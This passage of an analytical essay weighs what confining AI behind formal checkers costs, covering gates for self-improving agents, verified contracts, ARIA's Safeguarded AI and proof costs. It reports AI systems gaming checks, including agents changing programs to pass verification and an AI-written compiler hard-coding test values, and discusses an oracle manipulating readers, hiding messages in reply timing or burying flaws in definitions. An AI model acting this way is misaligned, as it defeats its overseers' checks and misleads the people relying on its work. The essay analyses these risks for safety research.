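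The shrinking limits can also block real improvements. In a simulation with one small but real gain, the test had a 28.7% chance of accepting the change at the 5% level and a 4.6% chance at the level for the tenth test. No valid test at that stricter level could exceed 14.6% with the same maximum of 512 observations. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test is bounded, a lifetime budget of this kind allows only a finite number of accepted changes on average, so the system must eventually stop improving.

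*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares several gates for accepting changes in agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows. The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably harmful, rather than the chance of ever accepting a bad one. PACE controls errors within each round but not across rounds. The greedy gate accepts any change with a higher validation score. The table averages the results over two models and three benchmarks, with five runs of 30 rounds in each setting.

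| Gate | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Proposed improvements accepted | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 |

TRUST rejected most real improvements but still gained about as much as the greedy gate. The 1.2-point difference could be due to chance, and the greedy gate did better in two of the six settings. Evidently, a gate can reject many good changes with little loss of overall gain if it accepts the large ones and avoids setbacks.

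SGM lost nearly all the gain under its strict guarantee, probably because it had only 200 validation examples. In the simplest form of the Hoeffding test, with n comparisons and an error limit α, the measured gain must exceed √(2 ln(1/α)/n). With 200 comparisons and SGM's error limits, this threshold is 19 percentage points for the first test and 28 for the tenth. More validation data would lower the threshold.

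TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With this experiment's settings, it guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes lower performance by 10 points or more. Even this guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing the same validation data inflates scores, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right correction from data.

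*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) restricts the system further, letting it change only a small add-on to a fixed language model and the software around it. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, its mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Sengupta notes that gates like these can only choose among behaviours that the fixed model already produces.

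### Proving what stays true after a change

A formal proof becomes practical again if it doesn't have to show that a change is an improvement. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model write and improve agents, but requires each agent to satisfy a contract on every valid input. For an airline's customer-service agent, the contract might forbid refunds that break company policy.

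SEVerA wraps each call to a language model in a filter. The filter checks the model's output, requests another if it breaks the contract, and, if retries keep failing, uses a fallback that Dafny has verified. Dafny also checks the program that combines these calls. The proof holds for any model weights, so training can change them without requiring a new proof. The proof also avoids the Löbian obstacle because it relies on a fixed filter rather than the improved model's reasoning.

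In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, SEVerA's agents never broke their contracts and outperformed the alternatives. They succeeded on 97.0% of tasks in a benchmark for adding annotations to Dafny programs, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. The contract there stops an agent from quietly changing the program to make it easier to verify. Such a restriction may not reduce an agent's capability, since it only forbids a way of cheating at the task.

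*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar division. Its agents can rewrite how they search for proofs, but not the Lean checker or the code that scores them. Neither design guarantees that a change improves the system. Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs satisfied the specification but performed very badly, so SEVerA still has to select agents by their scores on a set of examples.

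## Tasks for which no adequate specification exists

SEVerA could guarantee that its agents kept to a contract because somebody had written the contract. For many tasks, people can write only part of a contract, and for some they can't agree on what it should contain.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky took confinement to its limit in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks that an AI that only answers questions must be safer than one that acts. Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm, such as manipulating the person who reads its answers or hiding a message in the timing of its replies. Alice adds restrictions until she arrives at this design:

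1. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics.
2. The AI sends a proof to a verifier.
3. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the verifier.

People learn one bit per theorem. The AI can't produce a 1 for a statement that has no proof, and a 0 reveals little, because the AI may have failed or held back. Bob agrees that this system might work, but he says it is now useless. His argument has three premises:

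- The largest benefits need outputs other than verdicts on known statements.
- Choosing the right theorems is most of the work.
- An AI that chooses the theorems can influence the people who read them.

Bob sets a high standard for usefulness, which is that an AI could help protect the world from other, dangerous superintelligences. He concedes that Alice's machine might put some fields of mathematics decades ahead. AI systems have since settled long-standing conjectures, including Connes's rigidity conjecture. These results show that "useless" is too strong for mathematics, which is consistent with Bob's concession, but they don't address his claim about protecting the world. They also came with written arguments that mathematicians can read and build on. Alice's verifier would have revealed only that a disproof of Connes's conjecture exists, and only if somebody had listed the negation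 among the theorems.

Bob is right that a bare verdict is often of little use. Learning that 8,633 is not prime is less useful than learning that it equals 89 × 97, and a proof that some program meets a specification doesn't give anyone the program. But in the checked-result design, a gate can release the factors or the program after checking them. This output contains much more than one bit, and it may vary in ways the specification doesn't mention, such as how long the program takes to run. Alice's design is useless because it gives up this kind of output to close every channel, which verified work in general doesn't have to do.

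Bob bases the claim about choosing theorems on the experience of one research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Bob says MIRI has almost never had a precise theorem without knowing whether it was provable, so the machine would have advanced its field by a week or a month. MIRI worked on questions that nobody had yet made precise, but established branches of mathematics have many stated problems, and OpenAI could draw on about 4,000 for one evaluation. Software is somewhere in between. The specification for the compiler that Astra verified in Dafny was almost as long as the code, which suggests that specifying a program can take nearly as much writing as the program itself, though line counts are a crude measure of effort.

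Alice finally suggests letting the AI propose theorems. Bob worries that it would present a design for an AI, prove something true about it and hide a flaw that no human notices. A proof checker would not catch this, because the proof would be valid and the flaw would be hidden in the definitions. A choice among a million fixed statements can carry about 20 bits of information, whereas a page of new definitions can carry thousands.

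But the danger depends on which statements people act on. For example, when Theo formalizes a research paper, it invents its own lemmas, but people need to check only the main theorem and its definitions and axioms. An AI can therefore choose most of the theorems in a long proof without gaining much influence, as long as people control the final statement.

### From sorting a list to writing a good essay

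The reach of this arrangement depends on how precisely people can state what they want. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) offers an intuitive test. Two experts read a task description, and each writes a program to check the answers. If the description is complete, any answer that passes one program should also pass the other.

Sorting a list meets this standard, although the specification is easy to get wrong. *claimcheck* (2026) points out that a specification requiring only that the output be in increasing order would accept a program that always returns an empty list. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. With both conditions, the only acceptable output for 3, 1, 3 is 1, 3, 3.

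Drug dosing can be only partly specified. Two experts could agree that the amount of a drug in a patient's blood must stay below a toxic level and still disagree about the best dose. An AI can set the dose under a guarantee against overdose, but a pump that delivers nothing would also meet that guarantee, so doctors have to judge the quality of the treatment by other means.

A company can count the sales from a marketing plan only after it has spent the money, which is too late for a gate that must decide whether to approve the plan. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of verification as a separate limit on automation, since an AI must produce the work cheaply and a human must be able to afford to check it. In its model, the cost of checking rises sharply for tasks with long feedback loops. The company could run the plan in one town first and let a checker enforce a spending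 limit of, say, £10,000. This would replace an outcome nobody can check in advance with a rule that a program can check, but the rule would only limit the loss, not improve the plan. Engineers can sometimes test a design in a simulator before building it, although *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) notes that slow simulators and expensive solvers limit how much they can verify this way.

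People don't agree on what makes an essay good, so two experts would probably write different checkers. *Good Benchmarks* tells its readers to reject such tasks and gives the example "make this game more fun". Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's taste can be put into words. They collected 317 million judgements, such as votes, prizes and editors' decisions, about 2.8 million texts, and tried to predict them with three models. The first used only the results of programs, the second also used written criteria that a language model applied, and the third learned from the texts themselves.

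By one estimate, programs and written criteria together account for at least 85% of shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The unexplained part tends to grow as more people judge.

These percentages greatly overestimate what a formal specification could cover. A language model has to interpret the written criteria, so they are not exact checks. Even the programs include surface measures such as text length, which may help predict a prize without making an essay better. Spangher and colleagues found that the more a model emphasized written criteria, the more it lost the preferences nobody had put into words. An AI writer that had to satisfy a checklist might therefore produce worse essays than one without it.

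A hard task can still be easy to specify. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, concludes that the deciding factor is whether the specification is complete enough to check the result against. Old software is troublesome to work on partly because many of its requirements exist only in the accumulated code and habits around it.

*SpecGuard* (2026) applied formal analysis to 349 SWE-bench tasks with a disputed test. On tasks that involved heavy algorithms, the analysis reached no verdict in 68.9% of cases and was wrong in only 2.2%. On tasks that depended on a test's prepared data and settings, it was wrong in 27.4%. Some tests demanded behaviour that the task description never mentioned, and a faithful specification of that description may not settle whether those tests are fair. Because every task had a disputed test, the rates are weak evidence about ordinary programming.

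### Which occupations produce checkable work

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings imply that at most about 14% of tasks have anything close to an exact check. They also ranked occupations on their 0–100 index of suitability for reinforcement learning. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks scored 75 or 76, near the top. Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56 and office support 53. Construction averaged 8, mostly because its tasks need a physical body. Executives scored lower than workers at any other level of seniority.

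Some occupations whose work is almost entirely digital, including editing, writing and physics, scored low compared with how much a language model could speed up that work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink attribute this gap to output that is hard to verify or a setting that is hard to simulate.

The ranking is only a loose guide to where verified transformations could work, because verification is one component of the index and has one of the two lowest average scores. Marriage and family therapists rank above the median occupation, even though psychotherapy is the example of contested judgement in the rating instructions. They rank that high partly because many physical occupations score near zero.

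Power plant operators and air traffic controllers also scored well, because instruments quickly show them the results of their actions. An AI can be trained on those results, but proving in advance that its actions will be safe requires a formal model of the power plant or the aircraft.

### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such models can support strong guarantees any time soon. He was responding to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for provably safe systems and to a related plan called Guaranteed Safe AI. Three of his objections concern what a proof can cover:

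- **No complete model exists.** In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful might require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years.
- **Nobody can measure the starting conditions.** A map of one-millionth of a human brain took years of work and 1.4 petabytes of data.
- **A proof applies to the model.** Someone who receives a DNA synthesizer and a proof of its safety still has to establish that the machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

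Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but did not prove anything about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

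Steve Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. Instead of predicting what a sequence would do in a human body, a DNA synthesizer could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a government database or a review committee. A program can check a signature exactly, which leaves the difficult biological judgement to the committee. Biologists would have to wait for approval even for harmless sequences. Another commenter on Dickson's post similarly said that the original proposals included machines that can't make certain listed pathogens, and that this is much easier to specify than "harmless DNA".

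Omohundro's other main reply was that a proof can limit what a system does without predicting it in detail. The drug pump shows how this works. Suppose the toxic level is 10 units, the patient's body clears at least 20% of the drug each hour, and the pump then adds at most 2 units. If the level starts at 10 or below, an hour later it is at most:

> 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10

The same argument applies to every later hour, so the level never exceeds 10. Nobody had to simulate the patient or measure the exact starting level.

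But the proof fails for a patient with weak kidneys who clears only 10% an hour. With 2 units added every hour, that patient's level climbs towards 20. A cautious designer could assume 10% for everyone and limit the pump to 1 unit an hour, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. A patient who clears 30% would then level off at 3.3 units, which may be too little to work. Making the proof cover a wider range of patients therefore makes the treatment worse for some of them.

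A sensor recovers most of this loss. If the pump measures the current level c, it can safely deliver up to 10 − 0.9c units, and the patient who clears 30% can reach a steady 8.3. The guarantee now depends on an accurate sensor as well as the assumption about kidneys. This example supports both sides of the argument because the bound is useful and rigorous, but only as reliable as the model.

Bounds are harder to choose when an untrusted AI does the designing. Omohundro suggested that an AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows the engineers' rules. Another commenter answered that those rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could satisfy every rule. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. He proposed modeling every attack available to a specified class of adversary, which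 requires a far more detailed specification than engineers use today.

It is also easier to prove that a program resists attack than that it does not harm other systems. One commenter imagined a program that sends a series of innocent-looking requests to somebody else's database and triggers an unknown bug. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every other system the program might affect.

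The most practical example discussed was ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers formally verified part of its behaviour in 2015. According to one commenter, however, they assumed that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults, and used simulations to study many of the problems the proof uncovered. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that even a small language model of a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to analyse usefully. This is a good reason to put the proof in a gate around the model.

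Omohundro came to defend a narrower position than the original proposal. He said he mainly wanted proofs for more mundane things, such as software, hardware and records of how a component was made, and that judging DNA sequences, steering cars through cities and detecting bad thoughts in neural networks were not the easy gains he had in mind. Dickson also expects verified code to be worthwhile for important infrastructure. They still disagree about how far proofs can extend beyond these uses, but neither has a specification for an AI that never misleads anyone.

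### Building formal models of the world

The largest attempt to extend proofs beyond software in these debates is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the second version of its plan. The method needs three things:

1. **A world model** describes the system, such as a power grid, including what people don't know about it.
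2. **A specification** sets a limit, for example on how much an action may raise the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing.
3. **A certificate** gives evidence, which a small program can check, that the system stays within the limit according to the model.

Existing modelling languages mostly suit one kind of system. The programme's goal is a common foundation for all of them, so that one model can combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. The foundation should also distinguish risks with known probabilities from cases in which nobody knows the probabilities. The pump's designer, for example, knew that patients clear between 10% and 30% of the drug but not how many clear each amount.

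For the certificate, an AI might train a neural network to find a quantity that stays within a safe range whatever happens. In the pump example, a person could find one by hand, because the blood level itself is such a quantity. A power grid has far too many interacting parts for a person to do this by hand.

ARIA's original plan, from 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields behind a formal gatekeeper, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only that way. Ammann says that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

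The new plan reports no completed demonstration by the programme itself, which runs until the end of 2027 and still lists energy grids, clinical trials and medical devices as possible applications. The plan relies instead on evidence from HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. There, formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is impressive evidence for verified software, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove a helicopter will fly safely.

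For scientific models, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. This would extend what formal checking covers but guarantee less, because a climate model can be free of contradictions and still predict the wrong temperature. The programme also funds research on two questions that better mathematics alone would not answer: how to elicit knowledge that experts struggle to put into words, and how groups who disagree about acceptable risk should settle on a specification.

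### Redesigning the workplace to suit the proof

Adam Chlipala, who argued that one specification can block many unforeseen attacks, would extend what specifications can cover by building parts of the world that are easy to model, rather than modelling the world as it is. He would find a part of the economy where machines can make all the decisions, design it together with the AI agents that will work there, and write a formal description of what it provides to everyone else.

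His main example is a factory with no people inside. The robots follow fixed paths with markers that are easy to detect, so they may not need ordinary vision. They don't have to understand natural language or avoid bumping into workers. The specification covers the products that leave the factory and the safety of its surroundings, including a ban on toxic emissions. The machines can divide up the work in any way, as long as the proof shows that the whole factory meets the specification.

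Proving the whole system at once also reduces the number of specifications that people must get right. Suppose a system has 10 layers, with 9 specifications between them and one at each end, and each specification independently has a 5% chance of containing an error. The chance that at least one of the 11 contains an error is 43%. But if two neighbouring layers rely on incompatible assumptions, the proof of the whole system fails, which exposes the problem. People then have to get only the two outer specifications right, and the chance of an undetected error falls to 10%.

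Digital electronics already works this way. The voltage in a wire can take any value, but engineers design circuits to keep it near one of two levels, which programmers treat as 0 and 1. Programmers can then ignore the physics except in rare cases, such as when a cosmic ray flips a bit. Attackers have found other exceptions, such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring bits change.

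Chlipala's example of a finished proof covers a networked lightbulb controller, from its outward behaviour down to a description of its circuits. The proof assumes that the switch works, so it doesn't rule out a faulty switch starting a fire. The factory is only a proposal, and he acknowledges that specifying its products and describing the relevant physics would be hard.

Encapsulation could let a checker verify a lot of manufacturing, but it would require rebuilding the workplace. It would help less with work that consists of dealing with people outside the enclosed workplace. The factory's specification could fix the dimensions and strength of a chair, but the chair's designers would still need people to sit in it to find out whether it is comfortable.

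## Whether the cost shrinks or grows as systems become more capable

Better modelling languages and purpose-built workplaces would let checkers cover more work, but unconfined systems are also becoming more capable. Whether confinement sacrifices less capability over time depends on which grows faster, checkers' coverage or unconfined systems' abilities, and on how one measures the loss.

### Three measures that can move apart

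Forecasts about the cost of confinement usually concern one of three quantities:

- **Gap on covered tasks:** the per-task loss, as a share of the covered tasks that the free system solves.
- **Relative total loss:** the capability cost as a share of everything the free system solves.
- **Absolute total loss:** the capability cost as a number of tasks.

Suppose a checker covers 40 tasks out of 100, and both systems improve over a few years.

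| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Covered tasks the free system solves | 24 | 38 |
| Uncovered tasks the free system solves | 30 | 54 |
| Tasks the restricted system solves | 12 | 36 |
| Gap on covered tasks | 50% | 5% |
| Relative total loss | 78% | 61% |
| Absolute total loss | 42 | 56 |

The restricted system has tripled its output and almost caught up with the free system on the covered tasks. But it gained 24 tasks while the free system gained 38, so the absolute loss rose by 14. An engineer deciding whether to ask for a proof of a sorting routine needs to know the gap on covered tasks, but a company deciding whether to abandon the restriction will look at the absolute loss, because that is how many more tasks it could complete without the restriction.

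Wider coverage could stop the absolute loss from rising. To keep the loss at 42 tasks, the restricted system would have to solve 50 of the 92 tasks the later system solves. It solves 90% of the tasks it is allowed to attempt, so if that rate held for newly covered tasks, coverage would have to grow from 40 tasks to about 56. The relative loss would then be 46%.

Even this is optimistic, because people give more capable systems new kinds of work. If users added 50 open-ended tasks, none of them covered, and the free system solved half, the absolute loss would rise from 56 to 81 without the restricted system getting any worse. Keeping the loss at 42 would then require covering about 83 of the 150 tasks.

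### Proofs are getting much cheaper

For most software, proofs used to cost more than the bugs they would have prevented. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of the seL4 operating-system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof as of 2009, or about half a day of specialist work per line of code. He expects AI to make verification vastly cheaper and bring it into ordinary software engineering.

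The price of verification has already fallen a long way. The compiler that GPT-6 Astra verified in Dafny cost about 41 cents per line of code at list prices, whereas half a day of a specialist's time costs hundreds of dollars. An operating-system kernel in C is much harder to verify than a compiler written in Dafny, but the drop is still steep after a generous allowance for that difference.

Mathematics shows a similar trend. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by one of Lean's designers, reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent took three weeks to formalize the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how primes thin out as numbers get larger. The previous formalization took dozens of contributors more than a year, though the newer one may have benefited from their work.

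Some of the improvement comes from the software around the model. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized two research papers without human help, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines of Lean. An earlier version had stalled on the first paper after 12,910 lines, with 26 proofs missing. Its component for revising the plan had no access to the paper, and its component for writing proofs had a line limit. Aristotle, which had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, worked on the same paper for 40 hours and left two gaps, which its report described as the paper's deepest content.

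AI can also make specifications easier to write. The essay on Lean points out that a slow program simple enough to be obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. A person and an AI write the simple version together, then the AI writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent.

In one experiment, Claude wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, ran the library's existing tests on it, and proved that decompressing any compressed file under one gigabyte returns the original. It had little human guidance and no special training in proof. When the essay appeared in February 2026, a faster version and the proof that it matches the first were still in progress, so the experiment didn't yet show that the method produces verified code fast enough to replace zlib.

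### A fixed checker and a stronger prover

A better prover doesn't need a better checker, so trusting the checker takes no more work as the range of theorems it can certify grows. Developers may not even have to build special provers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explains that ARIA moved money from training AI models to building tools partly because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. He hopes AI companies will train models on the programme's tools, which would make the tools more useful.

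Interactive proofs extend this idea by replacing the written proof with a series of random questions, which a prover can answer reliably only if its claim is true. For example, someone who can't taste the difference between two colas can test a person who claims to, by secretly swapping the cups or leaving them alone and asking which happened. A guesser gets through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The checker can be far weaker than the prover. Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that a fast checker can verify in this way any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. This includes claims about who wins from a given position in many generalized board games, for which nobody knows a short written proof. *Models that prove their own correctness*, by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, applies interactive proofs to trained models,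 and Ammann lists it among the works behind the ARIA programme. The claim still needs an exact statement, so interactive proofs don't help with tasks that nobody can specify.

### When people stop reviewing the work

Confinement also becomes more attractive if errors in unchecked work become more common or more harmful. Programmers who find that AI code is usually good enough tend to stop reading it. The essay on Lean quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saying that he accepts every change without looking at it, although he later described a more careful routine for code he cares about. Human review was never a complete defence. Reviewers missed Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL security library, for two years.

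The effect on the net cost is less obvious because better systems also make fewer mistakes. In the example above, the early free system fails 46 tasks. Suppose reviewers catch all but 10 of those failures, and the restricted system makes no unnoticed errors. The restriction is then worthwhile if one unnoticed error does more harm than 4.2 solved tasks do good. The later free system fails only 8 tasks. If reviewers caught the same share of failures, fewer than 2 would go unnoticed, and the threshold would rise to about 32 solved tasks. If nobody reviews the later system's work, all 8 failures go unnoticed and the threshold is 7.

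Dropping review therefore makes the restriction far more worthwhile than it would be with review, though still less so than at the start. It could become more worthwhile still if each error does more damage, which seems likely when many systems run the same unread code.

### Free systems are taking on larger and vaguer work

Hsu, an OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American that reasoning models were at first very good at problems with one checkable answer, but that the tasks people actually want help with have more nuance. For instance, a response may be mostly correct with some errors. The interview also mentions editing a paragraph as a task that ChatGPT now does better. An edit can't be proven good without a specification of good prose, so progress on such tasks adds to the absolute loss.

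Much of the growth in unchecked work, though, is in software that could be specified but hasn't been proved correct. Ammann argues that the ability to verify software hasn't kept up with the speed at which AI writes it, and cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The original toolkit could serve as the specification for the new one, at least where its behaviour is right, but there is no proof that the new one meets it. Making such proofs easier to produce would help.

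Anthropic's AI agents also wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, according to the essay on Lean. The compiler can build a working Linux, but nobody has verified the compiler itself. It cost under 20 cents per line, about half the per-line cost of Astra's verified compiler. The comparison is very rough because the compilers, languages and models all differ, but it suggests that a proof no longer has to make a program many times more expensive.

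The difference in size is more striking, since the unverified compiler is about 21 times as long. Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. The essay on Lean predicts the opposite, because components proved against a shared specification fit together without the integration bugs that trouble large programs. This argument works when the interfaces between components are well specified, but when a change to one component alters what the others may assume, many proofs may need repair. Neither source measures how the effort of producing AI-written proofs changes with system size, which will strongly affect whether restricted systems can take on larger projects as unrestricted ones do.

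### Long proofs of short ideas

Some short arguments have enormously long formal proofs. Kurt Gödel announced a theorem to this effect in 1936. Take a consistent set of axioms, S, that is strong enough for arithmetic, and this sentence:

> This sentence has no proof in S shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

1. If S had such a short proof, the sentence would be false, and S could confirm that by examining the proof. S would then prove both the sentence and its negation.
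2. Since S is consistent, this can't happen, so the sentence is true.
3. S can prove the sentence by going through every shorter string of symbols and confirming that none is a proof. But because the sentence is true, any such proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.
4. A stronger system that has "S is consistent" as an axiom can use steps 1 and 2 instead, which take a few pages.

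A stronger formal system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable bound. A very capable AI might therefore find a short, convincing argument that a checker with fixed axioms could never accept in practice. People could add the missing axiom, but they would have to trust it.

This is a worst case, and the sentence is contrived. Lean's axioms are already strong enough for almost all published mathematics. In his replies to Dickson's post, Omohundro put the usual ratio of formal to informal length at 4 to 10. A constant ratio like that makes proofs longer but doesn't make the capability cost grow as systems improve.

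AI-written proofs are often longer than necessary for more ordinary reasons. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. It measured how much of the possible shortening each proof achieved by proving repeated arguments once and reusing them. For instance, a proof that needs the same 50-line argument four times can save about 150 lines by proving it once and citing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer than they would have been without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

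Most of the extra length came from automatic tactics, which produce long proofs of routine facts. Without those, OpenAI's proofs were no more compressible than Mathlib's. Mathlib is also carefully edited, which may explain part of the difference. Better tidying could fix this bloat, which isn't evidence that AI has reached the kind of obstacle Gödel described. But poor reuse could slow the fall in costs, because later projects can't use a fact buried inside one proof the way they can use a library theorem.

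### Loose specifications

A more capable system can also find more ways to satisfy a specification without doing what people wanted, especially when the specification is a set of tests. According to the essay on Lean, the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite but won't work for other programs. The essay says that proof, by contrast, "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs.

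A proof guarantees only the property proved. The main zlib theorem, for example, also holds for a compressor and decompressor that both return every file unchanged. The project's other tests would presumably catch such a program. An AI under pressure to find the easiest proof might find this trick early, and a more capable one could find subtler gaps that nobody thought to test for.

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, so people will have to audit those. Kleppmann also thinks the difficulty will move to the specification, but calls this progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He is right that this is less work than in the past, but once proving needs almost no human effort, specifications will account for most of the remaining labour, and that labour could grow if stronger systems require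 people to close more loopholes.

### Competitors who skip the check

A developer who waits for proofs may lose to one who doesn't. Formalizing and verifying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result added about 19% to the time. If checks added the same percentage to the development time of every generation of AI systems, a developer who waited for them would be a full generation behind by the time a competitor had completed about six. The developer could check one generation while building the next, but would be relying on unchecked work in the meantime.

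Kleppmann points out that developers may skip verification even when it would be worthwhile overall, because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Pressure to publish can also come from outside a company, as it did with OpenAI's October release of mathematics. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory panel had urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly. Withholding each result until Lean had accepted it would have conflicted with that advice.

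Competition can also favour proofs. The essay on Lean argues that verification stops being an extra burden where testing and certification already cause most of the delay. For example, software for a new chip may need months of testing, and an AI that wrote the code and its proof together could reduce that to hours. No completed case supports this prediction, and it depends on customers and regulators accepting a proof in place of their usual tests. If they require neither, a company that skips verification stays ahead.

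### The forecast for 2026

In his 2024 replies to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI systems to reach human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026. He thought this would "open the floodgates" to applications in safety and elsewhere.

AI systems have settled open problems and formalized the proofs, which is more than most PhD students do, but their performance is still uneven. When models write a Lean proof in one pass without feedback, they fail most PhD exam questions in analysis, and *Lean-GAP* (2026) finds that a substantial gap remains between informal and formal mathematics at graduate level.

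Most AI-written software still has no proof, despite impressive individual cases such as zlib, and formal guarantees for power grids and medical devices remain goals. Dickson predicted that major AI support for verification against serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. He conceded that AI would probably help with proofs, but expected the main obstacles to be modelling the world and writing specifications. So far, events fit both his view of the obstacles and Omohundro's forecast about theorem proving.

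### How far Lean lags behind prose

One way to measure the remaining gap on covered tasks is by the time between AI reaching a milestone in prose and reaching a similar one in Lean.

| Milestone | In prose | In Lean | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold-medal level | July 2025 | Summer 2025 | Weeks |
| Solving an open research problem | May 2026 | May 2026 or earlier | None apparent |
| OpenAI's ten research results | August 2026 | August 2026 | About a week of computing |
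| Navier–Stokes | September 2026 | September 2026 | 17 hours |
| OpenAI's 372 families of results | October 2026 | About 42% at release | Unknown for the rest |

The second row compares a famous problem with less celebrated ones. The prose result is OpenAI's solution to Erdős's unit-distance problem. For Lean, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports, citing the founding mathematician of the company behind AxiomProver, that the system had in some cases taken an open problem and produced a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours.

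For a single result and the best available system, the lag is now between hours and weeks. It became this short only recently. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, automatic formalization began to work in earnest in 2026. At the beginning of 2025, Kevin Buzzard, one of the best-known advocates of Lean, still insisted that he had never used AI for his work on Mathlib. The lag is longer for large batches of results and in fields whose basic concepts nobody has defined in Lean. It is harder to estimate for software, because the 100,000-line compiler has no verified counterpart.

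### What would settle the disagreement

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, makes the boldest prediction that the cost will shrink. He still wants verified code to replace the neural networks that discover it, as he and Omohundro had proposed. He now conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export as code. He points out that cats can't write code at all, while people can write down a modest part of what they know. His evidence includes the rise in DafnyBench scores from 68% to 96%, but the higher figure combines several models' successes, and the benchmark contains only covered tasks.

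His conjecture could be true even if the absolute loss grows. If a network's knowledge doubles from 100 units to 200 and the exportable share rises from 20% to 50%, the amount left behind increases from 80 units to 100. The exportable share would have to reach 60% to keep the amount left behind at 80.

Ammann and the essay on Lean come closest to arguing the other side, since both describe verification falling behind the production of code. But both also think that better tools could close the gap. Their disagreement with the optimists is therefore mostly about how fast coverage will grow, and several measurements could help resolve it:

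- **A repeated sample of real tasks.** Researchers could test free and restricted systems every year on the same random sample, and also on a new one that reflects what people currently ask for. The first would show whether the restricted system is catching up, and the second whether the work is moving out of its reach.
- **Cost by program size.** The same model could write programs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 lines with and without proofs. If the ratio of the two costs rises with size, restricted systems will have trouble with large projects however cheap short proofs become.
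- **Loopholes by model strength.** Researchers could give weaker and stronger models the same specifications and count the accepted programs that don't do what their users wanted. A rising share would mean that specifications need more work as models improve.
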